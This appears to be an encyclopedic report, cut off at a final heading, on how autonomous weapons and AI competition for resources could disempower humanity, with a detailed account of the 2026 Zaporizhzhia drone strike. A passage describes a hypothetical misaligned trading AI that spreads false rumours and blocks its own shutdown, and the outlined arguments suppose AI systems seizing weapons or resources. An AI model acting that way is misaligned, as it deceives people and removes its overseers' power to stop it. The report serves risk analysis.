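# Autonomous weapons and AI competition for resources as routes to human disempowerment

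## What human disempowerment means and how the two scenarios arise

Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) discuss it alongside human extinction, as an outcome that people might survive but that could still be nearly as bad. One proposed route is the use of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention (the next section gives the legal definitions). Another is competition for land, energy and other resources people need to live, which AI systems win.

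Imagine a country where drones and armed robots have replaced the police and the army, and obey a president and about twenty associates. Rulers have always needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, points out that even autocrats must keep some popular support or acquiescence. Most people in this country may be no poorer than before, and they keep some leverage because the president still wants their work and taxes. But they have lost their last resort, which was that soldiers might refuse to fire on them.

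A second hypothetical country has free elections and honest courts. AI systems do nearly all the paid work, and the firms that run them outbid households for building land and electricity. The economy grows every year, but rents and electricity bills grow faster than most people's incomes. People keep their legal rights but lose the means to live decently, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call the severe form of this absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside an apparently wealthy economy. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks.

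### Three terms, and the cases that pull them apart

Because the definition of human disempowerment above refers to "people in general", it can cover rule by a human dictator. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes domination (someone holds illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people lose the capacity to get food and shelter and build a good life) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). On his account, a single human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding. But nearly all of the president's subjects have lost their say, so under the definition used here they count as disempowered if they cannot get it back.

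"Diminished circumstances" is a weaker term. It means that people survive, but with much less wealth, safety or influence than they had or could have had. The comparison with what they could have had is hard to verify. People might grow richer than they are today and still fall far short of what was possible, but nobody can observe how much was possible.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Humans could survive a catastrophe of the second kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas.

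A rich population without a vote has less say than it could have had, so its circumstances are diminished in that respect. Whether it is also disempowered depends on what other influence it has. For example, citizens can strike if their rulers need their labour. If the population has lost these other forms of influence too, and nobody has a realistic way to restore them, it is disempowered, however comfortable it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count such disempowerment as one of three existential endpoints, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They concede that this classification rests on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A reader who thinks a good future depends mostly on wealth and health will consider the loss much smaller.

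A poor population that still governs itself is worse off but not disempowered, at least while the poverty is moderate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A parliament with no money to carry out its laws can still set goals, but it can't reliably achieve them. Permanent poverty could even be an existential catastrophe for a population that still governs itself. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes among its four classes of existential risk the case where humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.

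A loss of control that ends after fifty years is not permanent, so it is not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki likewise exclude any finite interruption of control. But many people would spend their whole adult lives in diminished circumstances, and nobody living in year ten would know whether the loss would ever end.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, addressed this problem with a different definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. They define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose the chance of escape is 2 percent and a future under the regime is worth next to nothing. Then the regime's takeover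 is the catastrophe, because it destroys about 98 percent of the expected value. A later escape would be a separate event that greatly increases expected value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the choice between judging by outcomes and by expectations as one of several questions that a definition has to settle. In this report, "existential catastrophe" refers to an actual outcome, and probabilities express uncertainty about whether it will happen.

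Permanence in this sense is hard to establish. A regime with a 1.4 percent chance of falling in any given year has a roughly even chance of lasting fifty years, but less than one chance in a million of lasting a thousand. Anyone who argues that machine-enforced rule would be permanent therefore has to explain why the yearly chance of its ending would fall almost to zero, not just why it would be low.

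A loss can also be permanent without being drastic, and outcomes short of existential catastrophe can matter as much as the risk of one. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which a strong world government would cut a 1 percent risk of extinction to zero but make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. A certain loss of 5 percent is worse than a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so on these numbers the government would do more harm than good, even though it would remove the risk of extinction and cause no existential catastrophe itself.

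*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses the word differently. It calls individual users disempowered when their perception of reality is distorted or their judgements and actions are inauthentic. This report excludes that sense because it concerns single conversations, and a person could be disempowered in this way while humans remain firmly in control of society.

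### Three kinds of cause

In the country with the robot police, people chose to use AI against other people, and the machines worked as their owners intended. The same outcome could have arisen without any president if the machines had pursued their own goals. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

Bales illustrates open-ended goals with a hypothetical stock-trading system. Suppose a firm trains the system to make money, intending it to trade profitably and legally until someone switches it off. Training instead gives it the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. On an ordinary trading day, both goals would lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour would differ once the system could do things the firm never thought to forbid, such as spreading a false rumour to move a price or blocking a shutdown that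 would end the income. It could do these things without malice or consciousness. Computing power and continued operation would be instrumental goals, which it would seek because they help it make money. A system whose only task is to advise on one trade within the next minute might also be misaligned, but it would have little use for extra resources.

Competition can produce a result that nobody chose. A company that requires human approval for each decision loses business to a rival that lets AI systems decide, so every company ends up letting them decide. This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, and Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

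Chin and colleagues note that the literature commonly sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, which is close to the same division. The division matters mainly because the remedies differ. Making AI perfectly obedient would cure misalignment, but a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous if a dictator controls it. The causes can also combine, since a government that fears its rival may deploy a misaligned weapon because nobody tested it properly first.

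### The scenarios in AI Impacts' list of ten arguments

*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* is a useful overview of the wider debate. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compiled it in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI. It has no separate entry for either scenario, but most of its entries cover part of one or both.

| Argument in the list | Core claim | Where it enters |
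|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with goals at odds with human welfare gain the power to achieve them | Both scenarios |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will surpass human abilities | Resources |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to more competent AI systems | Mainly resources, also military command |
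| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to steer them | Weapons, through runaway war |
| Human non-alignment | People with far more power choose futures that others find catastrophic | Weapons, through rule by a small group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Weapons, through mass attacks |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside trained systems, which makes undesired results likelier | Both, as a source of misalignment |
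| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition produces outcomes that no party wants | Both, through arms races and markets |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring large risks | Neither in particular |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed groups assign substantial probability to extinction or similar disempowerment | Neither in particular; it bears on likelihood |

The argument from catastrophic tools only partly fits autonomous weapons. AI Impacts wrote it about technologies other than AI whose development AI would speed up, whereas an autonomous weapon is itself an AI technology. Of the argument's premises, only the one about wider access applies directly.

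Among its counterarguments to the second-species argument, AI Impacts observes that powerful countries do not wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This is a fair reply to a prediction of extinction, but a poor one to a prediction of diminished circumstances, since colonised peoples lived in such circumstances. The point about eventual independence still applies, though it would help to know why the colonisers left and whether the same pressures would work on machines.

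AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, the fuller version of the argument from inferiority, also describes two ways that decisions pass to AI systems. Either people allocate decisions to them, or the systems manipulate situations to make decisions that nobody meant them to make. The first could happen through competitive pressure alone, while the second suggests misalignment. The main counterargument on the same page is that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people. This is a stronger objection to the first way than to the second, because ordinary software does not manipulate situations to expand its role.

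AI Impacts warns that the ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. Seven entries that discuss the weapons scenario are therefore not seven separate reasons to expect it.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100; that incentives and coordination problems mean someone will build it; that aligning it is technically hard, so some of it will be misaligned; and that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so such AI will try. This argument depends on misalignment, while the two below also allow for deliberate misuse and competition. Each premise is examined in the section named after it.

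The argument from autonomous weapons:

1. Autonomous weapons become good and cheap enough to do much of the work of soldiers and police, and they spread to more states, armed groups and individuals. *What counts as an autonomous weapon and how far such weapons have spread*
2. Their spread makes possible mass attacks, or wars that escalate faster than people can stop them, with damage from which societies do not recover. *Whether autonomous weapons could cause lasting catastrophe through mass attacks or runaway war*
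3. A small group that commands enough of them can rule without the consent of the people who used to carry the guns. *How a small group could rule without human soldiers*
4. AI systems come to hold armed force themselves, and people cannot take it back. *How AI systems could come to hold armed force themselves*
5. Defences, laws and rival powers neither prevent the outcome nor undo it. *What could block each route*

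The conclusion is that people in general lose control of armed force, and with it the ability to shape their own future. This could happen through mass destruction, rule by a small group or AI control of weapons, and any one of them is enough for the argument to hold. But a change that makes one more likely can make another less likely. If the weapons spread very widely, someone is more likely to use them in an attack, but a would-be ruler also faces more opponents who have them. Evidence of rapid proliferation therefore doesn't support all three outcomes.

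The argument from competition for resources:

1. AI systems, or the firms and states that run them, come to seek large amounts of rival resources, meaning resources of which one party's use leaves less for others. *Why an AI system might seize resources*
2. They outbid people for land and energy while AI labour pushes wages down, until many people's incomes no longer cover what they must spend to stay alive. *How AI could price people out of land, energy and food*
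3. AI systems strong enough to take resources by force do so, because no bargain that leaves people a share would hold. *Whether AI and humans would fight over resources or divide them*
4. Taxes, property law and public ownership do not make good the loss. *What could block each route*

The conclusion is that people live on much less than they had or could have had, if they survive at all, and lastingly lose the means to do anything about it. Again, either outbidding or seizure could lead to this outcome. Outbidding can happen even if every AI system is obedient and every contract is honoured, whereas seizure by the systems themselves requires some of them to be misaligned. The section *How likely the scenarios are judged to be* covers the probability of each argument as a whole.

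That probability is hard to work out for one argument alone. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which has given governments reason to educate people and extend their rights. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for military service, and AI labour would remove much of the need for citizens' work and taxes. People could still strike if only the army were automated, and they could still count on soldiers from their own families if only their jobs were. If both changes came together, they would have neither form of pressure.

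## What counts as an autonomous weapon and how far such weapons have spread

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects a target and uses force against it without human intervention. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* cites the ICRC's explanation that the person using such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The US military uses almost the same wording in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to update the directive.

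An attack can be broken into four steps. A person or machine finds an object, identifies it, selects it as the target, and engages it, which means guiding the weapon to it and setting off the charge. Both definitions depend on the last two steps. Software can find and identify every truck on a road without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a person decides which truck to hit.

A weapon can select a target without anything like judgement, using a target profile that can be very crude. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes the mechanism the ICRC has in mind, in which sensors pick up characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon attacks if they match a profile that people set in advance.

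### Hard cases

| Case | Finds and identifies | Selects | Engages | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Mine | Mine | Mine | Yes on the ICRC's wording; the directive leaves mines out |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Software | Software | Software | Yes on both |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Software | Software | Software | Yes on both |
| Drone with last-mile autonomy | Person | Person | Software | No |
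| Software that proposes targets | Software | Person | Person, with a separate weapon | No |

A landmine's target profile is a weight on a pressure plate. Whoever buries the mine chooses the place but does not know who will step on it or when, so the mine fits the ICRC's definition. It would also fit the directive's definition, but the 2023 edition excludes mines by name.

A ship's automatic gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, fires at missiles that would arrive before a sailor could react. In automatic mode, its radar and software carry out all four steps while the crew watches and can switch it off. Both definitions cover it because no person has to act before it fires. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person must decide before the weapon fires. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories.

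A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until there is something to attack. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. Its operators choose the area, and it attacks a radar there that transmits a matching signal, so the Harpy fits both definitions. If the operators had already located a specific radar and launched the Harpy at it, they would have selected the target themselves.

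Machines that select targets, such as automatic guns and radar-homing munitions, have been in service for decades. These weapons use target profiles that match few civilian objects, but cameras and image recognition allow a profile for almost anything visible. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers train image-recognition systems on thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person".

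Last-mile autonomy falls outside both definitions. A pilot finds and marks a vehicle through the drone's camera, then software steers the drone for the final seconds, staying locked on even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine both use this routinely. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to spot a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That is slightly weaker than saying a human chooses every target, and the difference matters if the software detects the vehicle and the pilot merely accepts it.

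Software that proposes targets finds and identifies them, but a person makes the selection. Maven, the US military's system for analysing imagery and other sensor data, works this way. According to +972 Magazine and the *Guardian*, so did two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which generated and ranked targets for human approval. The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon on either account. But if officers approved nearly everything on a list after a glance, the software would in effect be selecting the targets, and neither definition sets a minimum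 for how much thought an approval requires.

Outside these definitions, people use "autonomous" more loosely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI weapons caused by disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Ukraine has no formal definition. Its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. So a Ukrainian statement about autonomous drones may refer to drones that a person flies by remote control.

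### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian Molniya drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes Molniyas as aircraft made of plywood and simple parts, with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, that normally need an operator and a radio link. One of the drones failed to clear an apartment building near the station, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two deaths and nine injuries, and the death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

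*The New York Times* published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. It concluded that the operators had set the petrol station as the destination and that software on the drone had picked what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. Its data was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of object it could recognise and attack.

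The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but they do not show what it was aiming at. The code shows what the software could attack. The drone hit a wall before it reached any such target, so the claim that it was aiming at propane tanks is an inference. Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, lists petrol stations themselves among the objects the computers could recognise.

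Outsiders also cannot fully check the account. The technical findings come from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose a target. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, each containing an Nvidia module, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. Identifying the hardware does not establish what it did on 6 July.

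News reports differ on whether to call the drone fully autonomous, partly because they describe the operators' role differently. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports deaths without a human in the loop. Hindustan Times likewise says the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. But The Insider says they directed it to a specific petrol station, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says the software selected the "final aim point". If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, but if the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose which part to hit, which is close to last-mile autonomy.

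The ICRC's explanation supports calling the drone an autonomous weapon, because the operators did not know which object it would strike or exactly when. But they knew the intended place to within the size of a petrol station, far more precisely than someone who releases a drone to hunt for trucks across a whole district. Neither definition includes the word "fully", which suggests a machine that plans its own missions, and nobody claims that this drone does so.

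Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told *The New York Times* that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Autonomous drones may have killed people before then. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer describes a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. If the account is accurate, this is a much clearer case than Zaporizhzhia, because nobody had chosen even a building as a target. But the account describes a single test and comes from a company with a commercial interest in drones.

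### The V2U, and what Ukraine is testing

Evidence about another Russian drone, the V2U, predates the strike. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and they carried enough computing power to run recognition software on board. In the field, they flew where jamming blocked outside signals, selected targets independently and coordinated in groups by recognising visual markings on one another. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U finds its way by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it does not depend on satellite navigation.

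The V2U strengthens the case that the Zaporizhzhia drone was part of a programme rather than a one-off. It is only partly independent evidence, since Ukrainian analysts examined both drones and Bondar interpreted both for a wider audience. The CSIS study, from April 2026, says that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. This seems to conflict slightly with Bondar's description of the July deaths as the first documented ones of their kind, but both statements could be true because "casualties" can include the injured.

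CSIS describes the result as "not comprehensive autonomy but functional independence at the tactical edge". In other words, people decide where the drone should go and what sort of thing it should attack, and the software then does a narrow job without help. Such a drone can still count as an autonomous weapon under both definitions, but its software is far from the kind of AI that could run a war.

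In 2025 most experts would have said the technology was less advanced. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator. The V2U and the Molniya suggest that this is no longer true of every drone in the war, though it may still be true of most.

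Ukraine's position is ambiguous. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine officially does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The same article reports a ban on AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's enthusiasm for last-mile guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. By his account, given in an interview with *The Times* and repeated by Censor.net, the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. A government can test a weapon without officially fielding it, but a test that attacks enemy equipment is very similar to combat use.

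### Why jamming rewards autonomy

A pilot who flies a drone by radio needs to receive video and send commands. A jammer blocks these signals with noise, and both armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target. The pilot's transmissions also help the enemy find the pilot.

Last-mile autonomy lets a drone complete its attack if the link fails after the pilot has marked a vehicle. But the defender can jam further out, so that the link fails before the pilot has seen anything to mark. Software that also finds and selects the target needs no link at any point in the flight. Better jamming therefore gives the attacker a reason to let software choose the target, which is the last step left to the pilot.

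Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that a person fully controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. It has also used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. But a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and each drone still needs a pilot's attention. An army would therefore most want autonomy for flying many drones over long distances with few trained people.

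The risk of errors is a reason to keep human operators. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expects operators to remain necessary in the short and even medium term. He argues that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own may malfunction and endanger civilians or its own side. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares camera images with a map to correct a weapon's final course, and that a human should still make the final decision. An army that cares little about hitting the wrong people has less reason to wait for the software to improve.

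Autonomous drones can still be shot down. Three days after the Zaporizhzhia strike, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine had shot down an AI-equipped Molniya, the first confirmed interception of that version. Defenders have to hit each drone physically because they can't jam it.

### Prices and production

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that its forces were making ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year. The ministry says that humans decide on the use of this guidance, so the figure is evidence about last-mile autonomy, not about weapons that choose their own targets. It is also a government's claim about its own weapons, and the growth rate means little without the starting number, since a rise from 50 strikes a month to 500 would still be a minor part of the war. More drones, more AI modules or better aim could each have contributed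 to the increase.

The Jetson Orin costs from $249. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module called the TFL-1 from $150, which adds a camera and target-lock software to another maker's drone. The company claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10 to 20 percent to the cost of the drone. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten hits its target, so that each hit takes $10,000 worth of drones. The company's figures would bring that down to between $2,200 (five times the hit rate, 10 percent added cost) and $6,000 (twice the hit rate, 20 percent added cost). Vendors have reason to exaggerate, but even if the module added 20 percent to the drone's cost, it would lower the cost per hit as long as it raised the hit rate from 10 percent to just over 12.

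Production figures are a better guide to how many airframes could carry such software than to how many do. Russia's draft strategy, which CSIS examined, sets targets of around 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, but it covers civilian as well as military aviation. Ukrainian intelligence reports finding Jetson modules in Russia's V2U drone, in a variant of the Shahed attack drone and in the S-71M cruise missile.

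Machines are also replacing infantry on the ground. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine is in many cases using drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery instead. Ukraine adopted these machines because it was short of soldiers. Frontline units often have 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. This bears directly on the premise that machines can do much of the work of soldiers. But small crews still control the machines, so the case shows that a state can hold ground with fewer people, and not yet that it can do so without them.

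The United States is building much more expensive aircraft. Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, it aims to have more than 150 uncrewed jets, at about $30 million each, flying alongside crewed fighters by the end of the decade. The Air Force ordered two competing designs into production in June 2026. In October it said that an F-22 pilot had given one of them high-level tactical instructions in flight and that the onboard software had carried them out. The Air Force describes the first aircraft it received as semi-autonomous, and nothing in these tests indicates that the jets select targets to attack.

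China's best-known demonstration aired in January 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, and a military researcher said that an algorithm let them plan their own flight paths when jammed. Nobody has independently verified this, and even if it is true, it doesn't show that the drones can select their own targets. China's defence ministry said in March that weapons using AI must remain under human control.

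### Why the software spreads more easily than nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either takes large, specialised plants that other states can watch for, and material that goes into one bomb cannot go into another. A team that has trained a program to recognise trucks, by contrast, can copy it onto ten thousand drones at almost no cost, and can sell or leak it without giving up its own copy. The hardware is an ordinary commercial product. Losing a drone can also pass knowledge to the enemy. People who recovered the Zaporizhzhia module could read its code because it was unencrypted.

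The computers are physical goods, but they are hard to keep from a determined buyer. Of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS counted from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. China supplied under 9 percent. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive via China, which suggests that many American parts reach Russia through resellers. Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson in Russia and cannot track individual devices after resale. The module in the S-71M missile was made in March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

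A user of autonomous weapons still needs aircraft, explosives and people who can fit everything together. The Institute for the Study of War noted that models may also need further training to work in new or complex environments. A program trained on Ukrainian roads in summer, for example, might do badly in snow or in a desert. CSIS traces the Molniya to civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, but the Russian state then paid to standardise and mass-produce it. A small group could probably build a few self-targeting drones, but building tens of thousands still seems to take a state or a large company. All the self-targeting drones described here came from the two sides in one war, so they provide little direct evidence that such weapons have spread to armed groups or individuals.

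### How many weapons choose their own targets

The number of autonomous weapons is unknown and depends heavily on the definition. It has been in the millions for generations if mines count. For drones that recognise targets with a camera, the public evidence consists of a few Russian and Ukrainian types and a handful of reported attacks. The number of these drones can't be worked out from total drone production, the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes or sales of autonomy modules, because all three combine self-targeting weapons with drones whose pilots choose the target.

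Outsiders have difficulty counting autonomous weapons because a drone with last-mile autonomy and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what the operator did before launch. Investigators could read the Molniya's software only because they recovered an unencrypted module. Militaries may also change a weapon's software after buying it. One of the new American jets has already switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight.

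It is also unclear how often such weapons hit the wrong thing. At Zaporizhzhia, a drone missed its target, which people had at least roughly chosen, and killed three bystanders. Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniya drones since May but has not said how many it launched, so an error rate cannot be calculated from this one known failure.

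## Whether autonomous weapons could cause lasting catastrophe through mass attacks or runaway war

Until recently, killing thousands of people in a day took either many killers or a weapon that few states could build. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that software removes this limit. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compares the weapons to a search engine. Google can double its service by buying twice as many computers, without hiring a person for each query. Drones that find their own targets scale the same way, whereas piloted drones need more trained people on the ground as their number grows. In Russell's view, someone who could afford a few hundred thousand autonomous drones could attack a whole city or an entire ethnic group, so he counts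 them as weapons of mass destruction.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from technology, dramatised this argument in its November 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, militaries build tiny drones that recognise faces and carry an explosive charge. Terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* describes a sequel in which criminals use similar machines to rob banks and murder protesters. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, expected such weapons to be used mainly "by civilians on civilians", because they are small and cheap enough to spread. *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, warns of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands anonymously. The threat of retaliation does not deter attackers who expect to remain unknown.

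Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, also classes large drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but partly for a different reason. Drones in a swarm share information, so if one mistakes a civilian for a soldier, ten thousand may act on the mistake. Kallenborn likens this loss of control to that of chemical and biological weapons, which can drift onto the wrong people. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues almost the opposite. He thinks a state could confine a drone attack to one city, which it could not do with an infectious disease, and that the threat of such an attack would therefore make a better deterrent. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because even if owners could control swarms well enough to prevent accidents, that control would make the weapons more tempting to acquire.

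### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film within weeks. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of his article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he called the film good propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

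Scharre granted that the technology exists, that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could stop them, much as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds. He disagreed with Russell about scale.

Russell and several co-authors replied in the same magazine. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, a blog post from January 2018, reproduces part of their answer to the point about production, which is that the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, was already being mass-produced. This shows that governments will buy small lethal drones in bulk, but not that they will buy them to massacre civilians, which is what Scharre doubted. The distinction may be less reassuring than it seems, because a drone built to kill soldiers can also kill civilians. Choussat argues that indiscriminate killing is technically easier. On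 a battlefield, software has to tell friend from enemy and see through decoys and camouflage, while an attacker who doesn't care whom they kill can do without most of that.

Scharre wrote that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Jamming has since become much less useful against drones that need no radio link. Chicken wire would still work, but only where it has been installed. Choussat replies that a government can protect a parliament or an air base, but not every street and window in a city. Interceptors also tend to cost more than the small drones they destroy. But Choussat also reports that 75 percent of some types of drone made today never reach their targets, so defences are far from useless even when attackers produce drones in enormous numbers.

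The dispute over access depends on which weapons people have in mind. Russell compares small drones to Kalashnikov rifles, of which he says 75 million are in private hands, and he thinks it naive to expect armies to buy millions of these drones without losing any to others. Kallenborn largely agrees about cheap quadcopters, but he expects swarms that combine aircraft with armed ground vehicles to spread much less, mainly to major powers and perhaps to some middle powers such as Turkey.

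Kallenborn also offers the best evidence on whether terrorists could manage a large attack. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had around a billion dollars in resources by his estimate. It tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, but did it so badly that a member who fell into a vat of it came out unharmed. Russell answers that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous drones. This is a good answer because buying a finished product avoids most of the ways Aum failed, but a group would still have to buy, hide and launch thousands of aircraft without the police noticing.

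Terrorists have also been slow to adopt new technology. According to Kallenborn, militaries had remote-controlled aircraft for decades before Aum took an interest in them, and Aum was the earliest terrorist group he could find that did. Islamic State later used about 300 drones in a single month around Mosul. So the fact that no attack like the one in the film is known to have happened yet is only weak evidence that none will. It does count against Russell's more urgent claims, such as his 2021 estimate that a well-funded crash programme could field mass swarms in under two years, although no government is known to have tried.

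### What the numbers look like

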